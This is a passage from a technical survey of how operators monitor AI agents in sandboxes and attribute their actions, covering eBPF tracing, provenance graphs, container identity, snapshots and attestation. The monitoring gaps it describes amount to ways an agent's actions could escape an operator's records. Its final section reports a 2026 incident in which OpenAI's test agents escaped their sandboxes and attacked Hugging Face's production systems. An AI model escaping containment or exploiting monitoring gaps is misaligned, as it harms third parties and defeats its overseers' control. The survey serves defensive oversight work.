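ExecWeave also grades its evidence. A system call that strace attributes to a process can get an A, and a process seen in a snapshot can get a B. A file-change notification from the portable collector gets a C because it does not identify which process changed the file. An inferred link gets a D, and unclassified or missing evidence gets a U. A conclusion gets the weakest grade among the links that support it. With strace, the record that the script opened report.txt could get an A, but the conclusion that the agent's command led the script to open it would get a D because it depends on an inferred link.

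Wong and Chen tested the rule on artificial event logs. When several processes fit a command, ExecWeave made no link, as intended. But when they removed the correct process from the log and left one wrong process that fit, ExecWeave could link the command to that process. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did equally well, so these tests provide no evidence that ExecWeave's more elaborate matching is better.

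Snapshots can miss short-lived processes. In one test, ExecWeave detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and never when it took one every 500 milliseconds. At the slower rate, it detected a process lasting about half a second in all 30 trials. The record might therefore omit the example script's child process, and a missing process can also make a wrong match look unique.

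Snapshots also slowed jobs down. A job that normally took 0.09 seconds took 0.47 seconds with monitoring, and in paired runs the median increase was 409%. Two longer jobs took 85% and 62% more time. These jobs worked on files and processes and never waited for a model, so the figures are not directly comparable with AgentSight's. Still, a developer would notice a job taking 6.7 seconds instead of 4.1.

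Wong and Chen also ran one complete test with AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents, and a small model on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded all four requests and replies and produced a graph with 60 nodes and 61 links, three of which connected agents to processes. They did not test ExecWeave on Windows or macOS, or measure whether it helps people find faults.

AgentSight's best guess may be more useful than no answer to someone searching for the cause of a failure. ExecWeave's approach is better for deciding which of several agents deleted a customer's files, as long as the investigator remembers how a missing process can lead it to a wrong result.

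### Where the probes have to run

In all these tests, the agent and the monitor shared one operating system. They also share one when the agent runs in an ordinary container, because the container's processes use the host's kernel. The current tool's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, lists Docker containers among the targets the tool can monitor. The probes need root privileges on the host, but the agent can run as an ordinary user.

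Operators can also run AgentSight in a container, but that container needs privileged access to the host, so they should run the agent outside it.

The encryption probes depend on how the agent's software was built. Some agents, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, include their own encryption code instead of using the system's copy. AgentSight finds this code automatically if the operator starts the agent through AgentSight. It cannot use eBPF to follow conversations in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. For these it relies on Cursor's own session files, so the operator has no independent record of them.

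Process ancestry helps less when the agent's program runs outside the container and only its commands run inside, as in AISI's tests. The container software starts those commands, so they may not descend from the agent's process. The operator would then need a separate record of which container the agent was using.

Containers on one host also share the kernel's probes. *Ant Group's Cloud Workload Protection Platform (Ant CWPP)*, a Kata Containers paper on the Chinese financial technology company's security system, says that this sharing can mix up events from different containers and can also slow the containers down when many of them make frequent system calls and compete for the same monitoring programs.

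With gVisor, probes on the host would record the Sentry's system calls instead of the script's, so a tool like AgentSight would have to take the script's process and file events from gVisor's runtime monitoring. If the agent's program ran outside the sandbox, probes on the host could still capture its conversation with the model, but someone would have to link that conversation to the events from gVisor.

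In a microVM, the script's system calls go to the guest's kernel, so the probes have to run there. In Ant Group's system for Kata virtual machines, security software on the host uses a dedicated channel to load eBPF programs into each guest's kernel and receive events back. The logs include the virtual machine's ID, which makes it easier to assign each event to the right sandbox than when all containers share one kernel. The system runs in production and protects AI agent workloads, according to the Linux Foundation's *Ant Group Secures Their Platform with Kata Containers and eBPF*. It was built for security monitoring and does not match events to a model's replies.

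These records, like others made inside the guest, are unreliable once an attacker controls the guest's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a Firecracker system that instead records commands, network connections and file changes on the host, where they cross the microVM's boundary. It does not record each process inside the microVM, so the example script's child process would not appear.

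Wherever the probes run, the operator also has to protect the data they collect. By default, AgentSight saves recorded sessions in the folder where the operator started it, and the files can contain prompts, replies and other sensitive data. ExecWeave can check its files against a stored list of their expected contents, but Wong and Chen point out that this doesn't protect against someone who can change both the files and the list. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to agent records and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering or carry an attestation.

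## CLARION and the recording of provenance across containers

AgentSight and similar tools start from an agent's conversation with a model and follow its effects. Whole-system provenance uses a recorder in the kernel to log how information passes between processes, files and network connections across the entire machine, from start-up to shutdown, whether or not an agent was involved. An investigator can then trace a suspicious file without knowing in advance which process to watch. On a host with many containers, the recorder must also distinguish between objects that have the same name in different containers.

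### How CamFlow builds its graph

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, an open-source provenance recorder for Linux. CamFlow is built on Linux Security Modules (LSM), the kernel framework that SELinux and AppArmor also use. The kernel runs security checks at points called LSM hooks, before a process creates or uses something such as a file or socket. CamFlow runs last at each hook, so it does not record operations that another security module has just refused. LSM has no equivalent hook for outgoing packets, so CamFlow records those through Netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering framework.

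The graph follows a web standard called PROV, which has three kinds of node. Entities are data, such as files, messages and packets. Activities are processes. Agents are the users and groups on whose behalf the processes run (not AI agents). Links represent interactions such as reading and writing. The 2017 version had 24 types of node and 39 types of link.

If a process read a file and then wrote to it, a simple graph would contain a loop, because the file and the process would each depend on the other. CamFlow avoids loops by adding a new version of a node when information flows into it. Suppose the example script writes notes.txt, reads data.csv, and then writes report.txt. Reading data.csv creates a second version of the script's node. The link to notes.txt comes from the first version and the link to report.txt from the second, so the graph shows that, of the two files written, only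 report.txt could contain anything from data.csv.

As in other provenance graphs, the links show only possible influence. When processes share memory, CamFlow assumes that information passes through that memory whenever one of them sends or receives anything, which can create false links.

In the 2017 tests, compiling the Linux kernel took 2% longer with CamFlow and a simulated mail server took 11% longer. The worst result among the web and database tests was a 22% drop in operations per second. A single download of Google's home page produced 12.45 kB of provenance.

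### What completeness means here

A complete graph contains every flow of information between the objects that the kernel manages. CamFlow's claim to completeness relies on the LSM hooks because earlier researchers had verified their placement in the kernel. But Linux's developers placed the hooks to control access, not to track information flow, and later research found flows that the hooks missed. Pasquier and colleagues therefore wrote a kernel patch with extra hooks, which CamFlow has used since version 0.3.3. They did not try to prove completeness in 2017.

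In *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), Pasquier, Han and colleagues used the kernel's source code to work out what graph each system call should produce, then checked the results by hand. They claim stronger guarantees than earlier recorders offered, but assume without proof that CamFlow orders events correctly.

Operators can also choose to keep an incomplete record to save space. Leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the data in the download test by 20%. What an operator can safely leave out depends on the question they need to answer. They need every flow out of a secret file to find out where the secret went, and every flow into a report to find out what it was based on.

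### Two containers with the same names

CamFlow records the namespaces each process belongs to, so an investigator can separate one container's activity from another's. Many other recorders, including the widely used SPADE, rely on Linux Audit, the kernel's older logging system. Audit entries mix the host's names with the container's.

*CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shell in a container that starts another process. The new process is number 10 in the container and 3030 on the host. The log records its creation under 10 but its later actions under 3030. A recorder that treats these as separate processes shows a process 10 that does nothing and a process 3030 with no recorded parent. Chen and colleagues call this splitting of one process into two fragmentation.

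The opposite error is ambiguity, where the recorder treats two separate things as one. For example, the container and the host each have a file called /etc/passwd, which lists user accounts. Linux Audit records the same path for both, so the recorder shows them as a single file.

The two errors can combine badly. Suppose containers A and B belong to different customers on one host. In each container, process 1 is a shell that starts a program as process 7. A's program reads data.csv and writes report.txt. B's program reads an unrelated file in its own container, also named report.txt, and sends it to a web server. On the host, A's processes are 2100 and 2145, and B's are 2200 and 2260. The arrows in the table point from cause to effect.

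| What happened | Wrong graph | Corrected graph |
|---|---|---|
| A's shell starts a program | 2100 → 7 | 2100 → 2145 |
| The program reads A's data | /work/data.csv → 2145 | A's /work/data.csv → 2145 |
| The program writes A's report | 2145 → /work/report.txt | 2145 → A's /work/report.txt |
| B's shell starts a program | 2200 → 7 | 2200 → 2260 |
| The program reads B's report | /work/report.txt → 2260 | B's /work/report.txt → 2260 |
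| The program sends the report | 2260 → web server | 2260 → web server |

An investigator who follows the wrong graph back from the web server goes through process 2260 to report.txt, then through process 2145 to data.csv. This path falsely suggests that customer A's data left through customer B's container. It also omits the shell that started the upload, because both shells appear to have started the idle process 7. In the corrected graph, the path leads to B's own report and B's shell, and nothing connects the two customers.

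### How CLARION corrects the graph

CLARION extends SPADE to fix these errors. Chen and colleagues call a graph sound when namespaces have not caused fragmentation or ambiguity in it. Separately, they call a graph clear when it shows which activity belongs to which container and which part of the graph only records the container starting up.

Putting a container's label on each node is not enough for soundness. A label on process 3030 does not reveal that it is the same process as number 10. CLARION therefore works out how the container's names correspond to the host's, using a different method for each kind of name:

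| Name | How CLARION handles it |
|---|---|
| Process number | A kernel module translates the container's number into the host's when a process starts, and the graph keeps both |
| File path | CLARION notes which host directory becomes the container's root directory, and adds it to the front of every path |
| Network address and port | CLARION compares packets before and after the host translates their addresses, and labels each socket with its network namespace |
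| Shared memory and message queues | These have no separate name on the host, so CLARION labels them with their namespace |

CLARION considers simpler ways to match process numbers, but log timestamps were too coarse to show which creation event belonged to which process, and repeatedly checking the host's process list would have been too slow. The method for file paths needs no change to the kernel, but it depends on a start-up sequence that the researchers observed in the container systems Docker, rkt and LXC. A sandbox that sets up its files differently would need its own check.

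CLARION treats a container as the set of processes that share a process namespace. A file belongs to a container's part of the provenance graph if one of those processes accesses it, so a shared file can belong to several containers. Docker has an option that lets two containers share a process namespace, although Chen and colleagues write that container systems never allow this. CLARION would presumably draw two such containers as one.

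CLARION also recognises the sequence of events that each container system produces when it starts a container. Docker, for example, runs several helper processes before the requested program. CLARION marks these so that an investigator can set them aside and begin with what the agent's code did.

### Tests on attacks and ordinary services

Chen and colleagues reproduced attacks on three known Docker and runc vulnerabilities and compared SPADE's graph with CLARION's for each. In two cases, SPADE's graph split the chain of events into disconnected pieces. One of those graphs also implied that the attacker had altered a library on the host, when the altered file was inside the container. CLARION's graphs connected the pieces and showed the file in the container. In the third case, the two graphs were similar because the attack needed only one process in the container, but only CLARION's showed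 that the process was in a container.

They also counted errors while running common services. The table gives the results for four copies of the nginx web server running at once. A "separate piece" is a part of the graph with no link to the rest.

| Container system | Wrong or missing nodes in SPADE's graph | Wrong or missing links | Total links in SPADE's graph | Separate pieces, SPADE / CLARION |
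|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 376 | 7,492 | 119,128 | 49 / 31 |
| rkt | 828 | 65,022 | 425,550 | 66 / 36 |
| Mesos | 1,402 | 30,304 | 66,972 | 30 / 22 |

SPADE made 1,558 link errors with one nginx container under Docker, and almost five times as many with four. The counts cover only process creation and file access, so the real totals could be higher. The CLARION paper does not describe an independent check of CLARION's graphs, so the figures are better evidence that SPADE makes many mistakes than that CLARION makes none.

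To measure the slowdown, the researchers started each of ten services from a demonstration online shop a hundred times. Startup took 0.4% to 4.2% longer with CLARION than with SPADE. It took 3% to 15% longer than with no recording, and Linux Audit caused most of that increase. The paper gives no figures for slowdown after startup. Over 24 hours, CLARION collected 181.75 GB of logs from the ten services, 4% more than SPADE. CamFlow collected 312.56 GB.

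### saBPF and a separate record for each container

CLARION records the whole host and then sorts the events by container. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* (Lim, Stelea and colleagues, 2021) presents saBPF, a modified version of Linux's eBPF facility that can record a single container on its own. It lets an operator attach a small recording program to an LSM hook for a single cgroup, the kernel's grouping of processes for resource limits. Each container has its own cgroup, which sits inside a larger one if the container belongs to a Kubernetes pod. When a process reaches a hook, the kernel runs any programs attached to the process's cgroup or to the cgroups that contain it. An operator can therefore record one container, a whole pod or the entire host.

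Two customers' containers can then have different recorders with different rules. Their events also go into separate graphs, so a report.txt in one container cannot merge with a report.txt in the other. Lim and colleagues suggest running the recorder in a helper container beside the main one. The helper needs privileges that an operator should not give to the agent's container.

ProvBPF, a provenance recorder built on saBPF, was compared with CamFlow. The operator chooses what ProvBPF records before compiling it, so it has fewer rules to check while running. It also merges repeated events, so if a script reads a file in a hundred small pieces, the graph needs only one link.

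| Test | Slowdown with CamFlow | Slowdown with ProvBPF |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking the Linux kernel's source code | 18% | 1% |
| Compiling the kernel | 19% | 5% |
| Simulated mail server | 42% | 16% |
| Web server | 27% | 8% |

CamFlow's own developers measured slowdowns of 2%, 2% and 11% on the first three tests in 2017. The 2021 tests used newer versions of CamFlow and Linux on a different machine, so neither set of figures is a good guide to the slowdown an operator would see today.

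Calling an saBPF program from a hook takes about 15 times as long as calling an ordinary security module, but the call is a tiny part of the work. At one hook, SELinux's decision about whether to allow an operation took 2,000 times as long as the ordinary call.

### How much of the record arrives

Lim and colleagues say that saBPF avoids the missing records common in other audit tools. Tests published in August 2026 had much worse results. For *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues ran five open-source recorders through three heavy workloads: 50,000 web connections, 50,000 file writes and 50,000 runs of a short program. They knew how many events each workload should produce, so they could estimate how many were missing from each log.

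The four recorders that build graphs (CamFlow, ProvBPF, SPADE and ConProv) lost 90% to 100% of the events in most workloads. CamFlow lost no events from the short program, but it lost 95% to 96% in the other two workloads and slowed them by 55% and 45%. SPADE lost 91% to 99%. The fifth recorder, eAudit, lost no events and slowed the network workload by 5.9% and the file workload by 12%. It produces a stream of system calls, so someone still has to build the graph afterwards.

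These results may be consistent with the earlier claims about LSM hooks. A hook can ensure that the kernel calls the recorder every time, but each record must then pass through a buffer to the program that stores it. Records are probably lost in that buffer when events arrive faster than the program can handle them. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would produce far fewer events per second than these workloads, but installing packages or compiling a large project could produce similar bursts. As with gVisor's event stream, an investigator should check for lost events before treating a missing link as evidence that no connection existed.

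Houssel and colleagues could not test CLARION because its developers never released the code. CLARION uses Linux Audit, as SPADE does, so correct names would not protect it from the same kind of event loss. Chen and colleagues put attacks that cause missed events outside the scope of their paper.

The accuracy of the events that do arrive depends on where the recorder collects them. For 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 (69%), a recorder that reads a call's details as the call begins cannot be sure that they match what the kernel then does. LSM hooks run later in the call and are more reliable in this respect. But it is still unclear whether they cover every flow, since Linux has adopted only some of the extra hooks researchers have proposed. None of the recorders' developers had verified that the events they chose were enough to build a complete graph.

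Houssel and colleagues also tested which method of recording a single container uses the least extra processor time. They ran two identical containers and recorded only one, using an eBPF program attached to an LSM hook. The table shows the extra processor time each method used.

| When the recorder discards the other container's events | Network | Files | Starting processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the eBPF program runs | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
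| Inside the eBPF program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| Later, outside the kernel | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

Attaching the program to a single cgroup, as saBPF does, added the least overhead every time. Linux has had a similar feature since version 6.0, so operators no longer need a modified kernel to do this. Each program in this test recorded only one type of event, such as the creation of a file, and a full provenance recorder would add more overhead.

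Houssel and colleagues conclude that most existing provenance systems are unsuitable for security work. Of the eight they reviewed, only SPADE still has active maintainers. They recommend building future systems on maintained monitoring tools such as Tracee and Tetragon, although most of the monitoring tools they tested were also slow and lost events.

### The kernel that the recorder trusts

All these recorders depend on the kernel they run in. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers do not control the kernel or Linux Audit, and Pasquier and colleagues assume that the whole kernel starts in a trusted state. A kernel fault like Copy Fail could break that assumption. CamFlow can work with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that helps another computer check which kernel and programs a machine has loaded. This check, called attestation, can reveal a replaced kernel, but the genuine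 kernel may still contain a fault.

A provenance graph from the host's kernel also stops at the boundary of any sandbox with its own kernel. For a microVM, the graph would contain the Firecracker process and its disk image but no nodes for the script. For gVisor, it would contain the Sentry's activity, and an operator would have to graph the script from the events the Sentry exports.

For a microVM, the operator could run CamFlow in the guest's kernel, but its records would have the same weakness as other records made inside a guest. CamFlow can join graphs from different machines by identifying each network packet from details such as its addresses, ports and sequence number, which the sender's and receiver's recorders can both log. If a router changes the addresses, the investigator has to match packets by their contents, size or timing instead.

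Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a sandbox, cause a further problem. Pasquier and colleagues exclude machines that use them, because restoring a checkpoint moves the system back in time and the provenance graph depends on time only moving forward. A restored guest would have no record of what it did after the checkpoint unless the operator had stored that part of the graph elsewhere. CamFlow also labels nodes with a machine number and a boot number. Two guests restored from the same checkpoint could start with the same numbers, and their histories could merge as the two report.txt files did.

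## Kubernetes Agent Sandbox and the identity of a sandbox

A recorder that distinguishes between containers, such as CLARION, can show which container read data.csv but not whose task the container was running, because only the software that assigns tasks to containers has that information. Kubernetes Agent Sandbox is part of that software on a growing number of platforms, and its documentation shows several points where an operator can lose the link between a task and its sandbox.

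Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. An operator describes what should run, and programs called controllers start, replace and delete pods to match the description. The usual descriptions suit websites, where copies of a program are interchangeable. An agent needs its own pod with files that persist, and it is often idle for long periods between bursts of work. Operators could already approximate this setup by combining three existing features, but according to Kubernetes (2026), doing so for every agent "becomes an operational nightmare".

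### Templates, pools and claims

Agent Sandbox adds a new type of object, the Sandbox, to the cluster's database. Each Sandbox describes one pod, its storage and when to delete it. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* lists a "stable identity" among the project's main features, meaning a hostname and network identity that let other programs find the sandbox again.

Starting a new pod takes about a second, which a user waiting for an agent would notice, so the project can start pods in advance. A SandboxTemplate describes the pod, a SandboxWarmPool keeps a chosen number of Sandboxes running from that template, and a SandboxClaim takes one for a particular user or task. Ownership of that Sandbox then passes from the pool to the claim, and the pool starts a replacement.

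The project leaves isolation to other software, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, which the operator specifies in the template. The identity and lifecycle features work without either (Red Hat, 2026). If the template doesn't specify a runtime, the Sandbox uses the cluster's default, usually an ordinary container, so an investigator who sees "Sandbox" in a log still has to check which runtime it used. Kubernetes offers an optional rule that rejects any Sandbox without gVisor, and Google's managed version includes a similar rule on recent clusters.

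Under the default network rules, sandboxes made from a template accept connections only from the project's own router. They can reach the public internet but not the cluster's internal addresses or its metadata server, so the example script could still upload data.csv to any public address.

### Seven identifiers compared

A record of the script reading data.csv could carry any of the seven identifiers in the table. An ideal identifier would belong to a single sandbox, last for the whole task, and never be reused. The code inside the sandbox would also be unable to choose it.

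| Identifier | Unique to one sandbox? | Lasts for the whole task? | Safe from reuse? | Outside the code's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process number on the host | Only on that host, while the process runs | No, a task may use many processes | No | Yes, the host's kernel assigns it |
| Control group | Only on that host | Until the container or pod ends | Depends on how the host's software names groups | Yes, unless the container has permission to change its groups |
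| Container ID | Yes, in practice | No, a restart produces a new one | Yes, in practice | Yes, the container software assigns it |
| Pod UID | Yes | Until Kubernetes replaces the pod | Yes | Yes, Kubernetes assigns it |
| Virtual machine ID | Only if the host's software makes it so | Until the machine ends | Depends on the host's software | Yes, if the record uses the host's ID |
| Workload credential (SPIFFE) | Often not | The name does, but each certificate soon expires | No, new copies of a program can get the same name | Partly: the code can't choose the name but may be able to use the credential |
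| Attestation | No, identical software produces the same result | It describes the software at one moment | No | Yes, if the hardware and the signing service are sound |

The Pod UID comes closest to identifying a sandbox. Kubernetes gives every object, including Sandboxes and claims, a UID that it does not reuse during the cluster's lifetime. Names are less reliable identifiers because someone can delete a Sandbox and give its name to a new one.

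A monitor on the host often has to start from a process ID. It can look up the process's control group, whose path on a Kubernetes machine usually includes the Pod UID. This also works for gVisor and Kata, but the UID then identifies only the sandbox as a whole, not the program inside it that opened data.csv.

Text that comes out of a sandbox does not reliably identify the sandbox. In a Kubernetes example that uses Kata, a small program reads the caller's name from a web request and instructs the model to begin every reply with "I am [caller's name]'s agent". If Alice receives a reply that begins "I am Bob's agent", the routing is broken. The greeting can therefore catch mistakes, but a correct greeting proves little when the agent may be hostile, because code in the wrong sandbox could produce the same words.

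### A sandbox that starts before its session

A pooled sandbox already has a Pod UID when it is assigned to a user. Kubernetes' *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* describes how this works with Anthropic Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the model and the conversation while the operator's cluster runs the commands. A small dispatcher program collects work from Anthropic's queue and assigns each session to a waiting pod. The project calls this late binding.

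The times below are invented, but the order of events follows the documentation.

| Time | Event | What the operator can link |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | The pool starts a Sandbox and its pod | The Sandbox and the pod |
| 08:40:00 | The dispatcher collects work for session A | Nothing yet: the session has no pod |
| 08:40:00 | The dispatcher creates a claim, which takes the waiting Sandbox | The claim, the Sandbox and the pod |
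| 08:40:01 | The dispatcher sends the session ID to the pod | The session and the pod |
| 08:40:05 | The agent's script reads data.csv | The file read and session A |
| 08:55:00 | The session goes idle and the controller deletes the Sandbox | Whatever the operator has saved |

For the first 40 minutes, a monitor has no session ID to attach to the events it records. If a faulty program in the image contacted an unknown server at 08:10, that event should be attributed to the pool, not to the user who later received the pod. The monitor should therefore store the Pod UID with every event, and the operator needs a separate record of when each pod joined a session.

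This record is simple here because each pod serves one session. Anthropic's reference setup uses long-running workers that take one session after another and share a working folder. In that setup, one Pod UID would cover many users' sessions, and an investigator would have to separate them by time, as with a reused microVM.

The binding also has to come from the dispatcher, so the documentation recommends network rules that let only the dispatcher contact a waiting pod. Without them, another program in the cluster might be able to send the pod a false session ID.

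An operator can avoid late binding by putting the session ID in the claim's environment variables. Kubernetes cannot add these to a running pod, so such a claim always starts a new one. The pod then belongs to its session from the beginning, but the operator loses the time that the pool was meant to save.

The reference dispatcher attaches the session ID to the claim as a label, so a monitoring tool that reads only the pod's labels would miss it. The project does put the claim's name and UID on the pod for outside services to use. The UID is the safer identifier because, according to Kubernetes, callers can choose a claim's name, and the project's developers had to allow for claims that people delete and recreate. Version 0.4.3 of the project changed a timing measurement to identify claims by both name and UID. It also fixed a fault that could cause duplicate assignments when the controller's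 information about the cluster was out of date, so an investigator looking at records from an older version should check that each claim had exactly one Sandbox.

Pods from one pool may also run different software. When an operator updates a template, the pool by default keeps the waiting Sandboxes it made from the old version, so a session that starts after the update can receive the older image.

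### Restarts and resumed sandboxes

One task can also outlast several containers, and sometimes several pods.

| Event | Container ID | Pod UID | Sandbox UID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes restarts a crashed container in its pod | New | Same | Same |
| An operator suspends a Sandbox and later resumes it | New | New | Same |
| The controller replaces a failed pod | New | New | Same |
| Someone deletes a Sandbox and creates another with the same name | New | New | New |

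If an agent read data.csv on Monday and uploaded it on Tuesday after its Sandbox was resumed, a search for Monday's container ID or Pod UID would miss the upload. The Sandbox UID is the same on both days, so the operator needs a list of every pod each Sandbox has had to connect the read to the upload.

According to the Kubernetes reference for the current API, suspending a Sandbox ends its pod but keeps the Sandbox object and its storage volumes, and resuming it creates a new pod with those volumes attached. Running programs stop, and files outside the volumes are lost. The project's March 2026 introduction described idle environments as able to "resume exactly where they left off", but under the current API this is true only of files on the volumes.

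The new pod also follows the Sandbox's current description. If the operator changed the image while the Sandbox was suspended, the same Sandbox continues with different software. A log should therefore include each pod's image. Podala Narasimha recommends specifying images by a hash of their contents. This also helps an investigator, because an ordinary image name may later refer to new contents.

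While a Sandbox is suspended, and after it expires, its database entry no longer shows the pod's network addresses or the machine it ran on. If an investigator later finds an internal address and a time from last week in a firewall log, they can't match them to the Sandbox unless the operator copied the pod's details elsewhere while it was running.

By default, a failed pod stays in place, where it may still contain evidence. If operators choose automatic replacement instead, the controller deletes the failed pod and creates a new one. If the replacements keep failing, it waits five seconds before the next attempt and doubles the delay each time, up to five minutes. This suits an agent that has to keep working, but the Sandbox may go through a dozen Pod UIDs in an hour.

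### Copies of one snapshot

Platforms that use microVMs can avoid a slow start by saving a snapshot of a running machine once and restoring copies from it. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes Firecracker microVMs that start from snapshots in under a second and run for up to eight hours.

A snapshot contains the guest's memory, including values that are supposed to be unique, such as the identifiers, random numbers, kernel store of randomness and cryptographic tokens listed in Firecracker's snapshot documentation. Two guests resumed from the same snapshot may therefore choose the same "random" request ID or encryption key. If a remote service relied on that request ID to tell sessions apart, it could combine two customers' sessions. Firecracker's developers consider it insecure to resume the same state more than once without a reliable way to make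 such values unique again.

Their main remedy is a small virtual device, VMGenID, that gives the guest a new random 16-byte number each time the guest resumes from a snapshot. Linux has supported the device since version 5.18. When the number changes, the guest's kernel uses it to reseed its random number generator, so later random numbers differ between copies. The kernel does this shortly after the guest resumes, which leaves a brief gap before the reseeding.

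VMGenID does not change values that programs created before the snapshot. A web server's session key or the state of a library's own random number generator would be the same in every copy unless the software replaced it. An operator can reduce the problem by taking the snapshot before any program creates keys or identifiers, and by giving each copy its credentials only after it starts.

Copies also resume with the same network address. Firecracker's documentation recommends putting each copy in its own network namespace on the host and translating its address there, so that traffic from different copies can be told apart from outside. Records made on the host should use host identifiers, such as the Firecracker process ID, because any ID from inside the guest may be a duplicate.

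On Google Cloud, Agent Sandbox can use a different kind of snapshot to save idle agents and resume them in seconds. In version 0.4.5, Kubernetes removed an option in its Python software for restoring an earlier snapshot through a new claim. It also began requiring snapshot management rules to group snapshots by a label made from the Sandbox's name. Both changes tie a snapshot more closely to the Sandbox it came from.

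### Credentials that a sandbox can present

A remote service can't look up a Pod UID in someone else's cluster, so the sandbox has to present a credential with its request. SPIFFE is an open standard for such credentials. An issuing service checks the requesting program's properties, then issues a short-lived certificate or token containing the program's name.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on identity for AI agents and judges SPIFFE the most mature option for authentication. It says that workload identity can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent. This depends on how the operator chooses the names. A common scheme uses the pod's service account, the Kubernetes account it runs under, so every sandbox from one template would have the same name. To tell them apart, the operator has to include something unique to each sandbox in its name,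 such as the Pod UID. Copies of a snapshot could still share a credential if it was in memory when the operator saved the machine.

Even a unique credential authenticates only "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it. If the agent's code can use the credential, the signature on a request to delete a database proves that the request came from that sandbox, or from someone who stole the credential, but not that the user wanted the deletion.

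Using a Kubernetes credential to identify a sandbox conflicts with ordinary security advice. Podala Narasimha recommends giving sandboxes for generated code no Kubernetes credential at all, and Agent Sandbox withholds it by default when creating a sandbox from a template. This leaves the code less to steal, but it also removes one means of identifying the sandbox. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's controlling program runs elsewhere and sends its actions through a gateway. A token can name both the user and the agent, so a log of those actions shows who was responsible. The token does not name the sandbox that ran the agent's script, so that information has to come from the operator's session records.

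The self-hosted setup for Anthropic's agents puts one Anthropic credential in each pod, but all pods in the same environment share the same key. Anyone who holds the key can use it, so a request made with it identifies the environment but not the pod. Sharing keys is common practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which also involved a shared credential, is an example of why this matters.

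### What attestation adds

In attestation, a trusted component hashes the software that a machine loads at startup, and the hash is signed with a key outside the sandbox's control. Someone elsewhere can then compare the hash with one they have approved. In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for its ordinary rented machines (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure a machine to exclude their own administrators, but they could not verify that a particular machine had that configuration.

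AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), operators of AWS's Kubernetes service can run a pod in its own Firecracker microVM by changing one field in the pod's description. The service has no extra charge, but it limits capacity. Sandboxes can't directly access graphics processors, each virtual processor supports at most five sandboxes, and sandboxes get only half the computing power on machines that use simultaneous multithreading.

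*AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) describes a confidential mode in which AWS's key service releases a decryption key only after the system underneath the sandbox proves, through attestation, which code is running in the sandbox. Suppose that data.csv is encrypted, and its owner has approved an image that contains Python and the agent's worker program. A sandbox with an altered worker would not get the key. The owner no longer has to trust the operator about which software opened the file, but does have to trust AWS's hardware and signing service.

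For an agent, "which code is running" has to be read more narrowly, because most of the code that matters doesn't exist when the sandbox starts. The approved Python program will run whatever script the model writes an hour later. The hash of the starting image would be the same whether that script summarised data.csv or sent it to a stranger. To find out which script ran, an investigator needs a record of the agent's activity, such as one from gVisor's event stream or a monitor in the guest's kernel.

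Attestation can show that the approved monitor was part of the image, which makes the guest's own record somewhat more trustworthy. It can't show that the monitor still worked properly after the agent's code had run beside it. The image hash is also the same for every sandbox started from that image, so an operator has to pair it with an identifier for the particular sandbox.

### How PROV-AGENT represents an agent

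*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) approaches identity differently, by adding AI agents to the PROV standard that CamFlow uses. An AI agent becomes a type of PROV agent, a role that CamFlow gives only to users and groups. Each time the agent runs a tool or calls a model, that is recorded as an activity, and prompts and replies are recorded as data. An investigator can trace a result back to the tool that produced it, then to the model's reply that led to the tool's use, and then to the prompt.

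In the running example, the graph could identify the research assistant that asked for report.txt. It would not automatically identify the sandbox where the script ran, because the graph represents an AI agent as a participant in a workflow, not as a container or virtual machine. One agent may use several sandboxes during a task, and many copies of an agent may run at once.

PROV-AGENT's records also come from software that developers add to the agent's program, so they are not an independent check on a compromised agent. PROV lets people attach extra details to an activity, so if the operator stored the Sandbox UID and Pod UID with each tool run, an investigator could compare the agent's account with the host's record of the same pod.

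## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes got onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For more than a week, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Both companies had plenty of records, but an identifier such as a Pod UID means nothing outside the cluster that issued it. The companies eventually found the connection through details that nobody had included for that purpose.

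The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI uses the test to measure how good its models are at hacking, so it ran them without the safeguards that protect its public products. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

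### The arrangement OpenAI intended

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache that applied central rules.

Containers that needed extra software requested it from a shared service inside OpenAI's research network instead of contacting public package registries. The service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory, could download packages from the internet and keep them for later requests. OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent unauthorised traffic and "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

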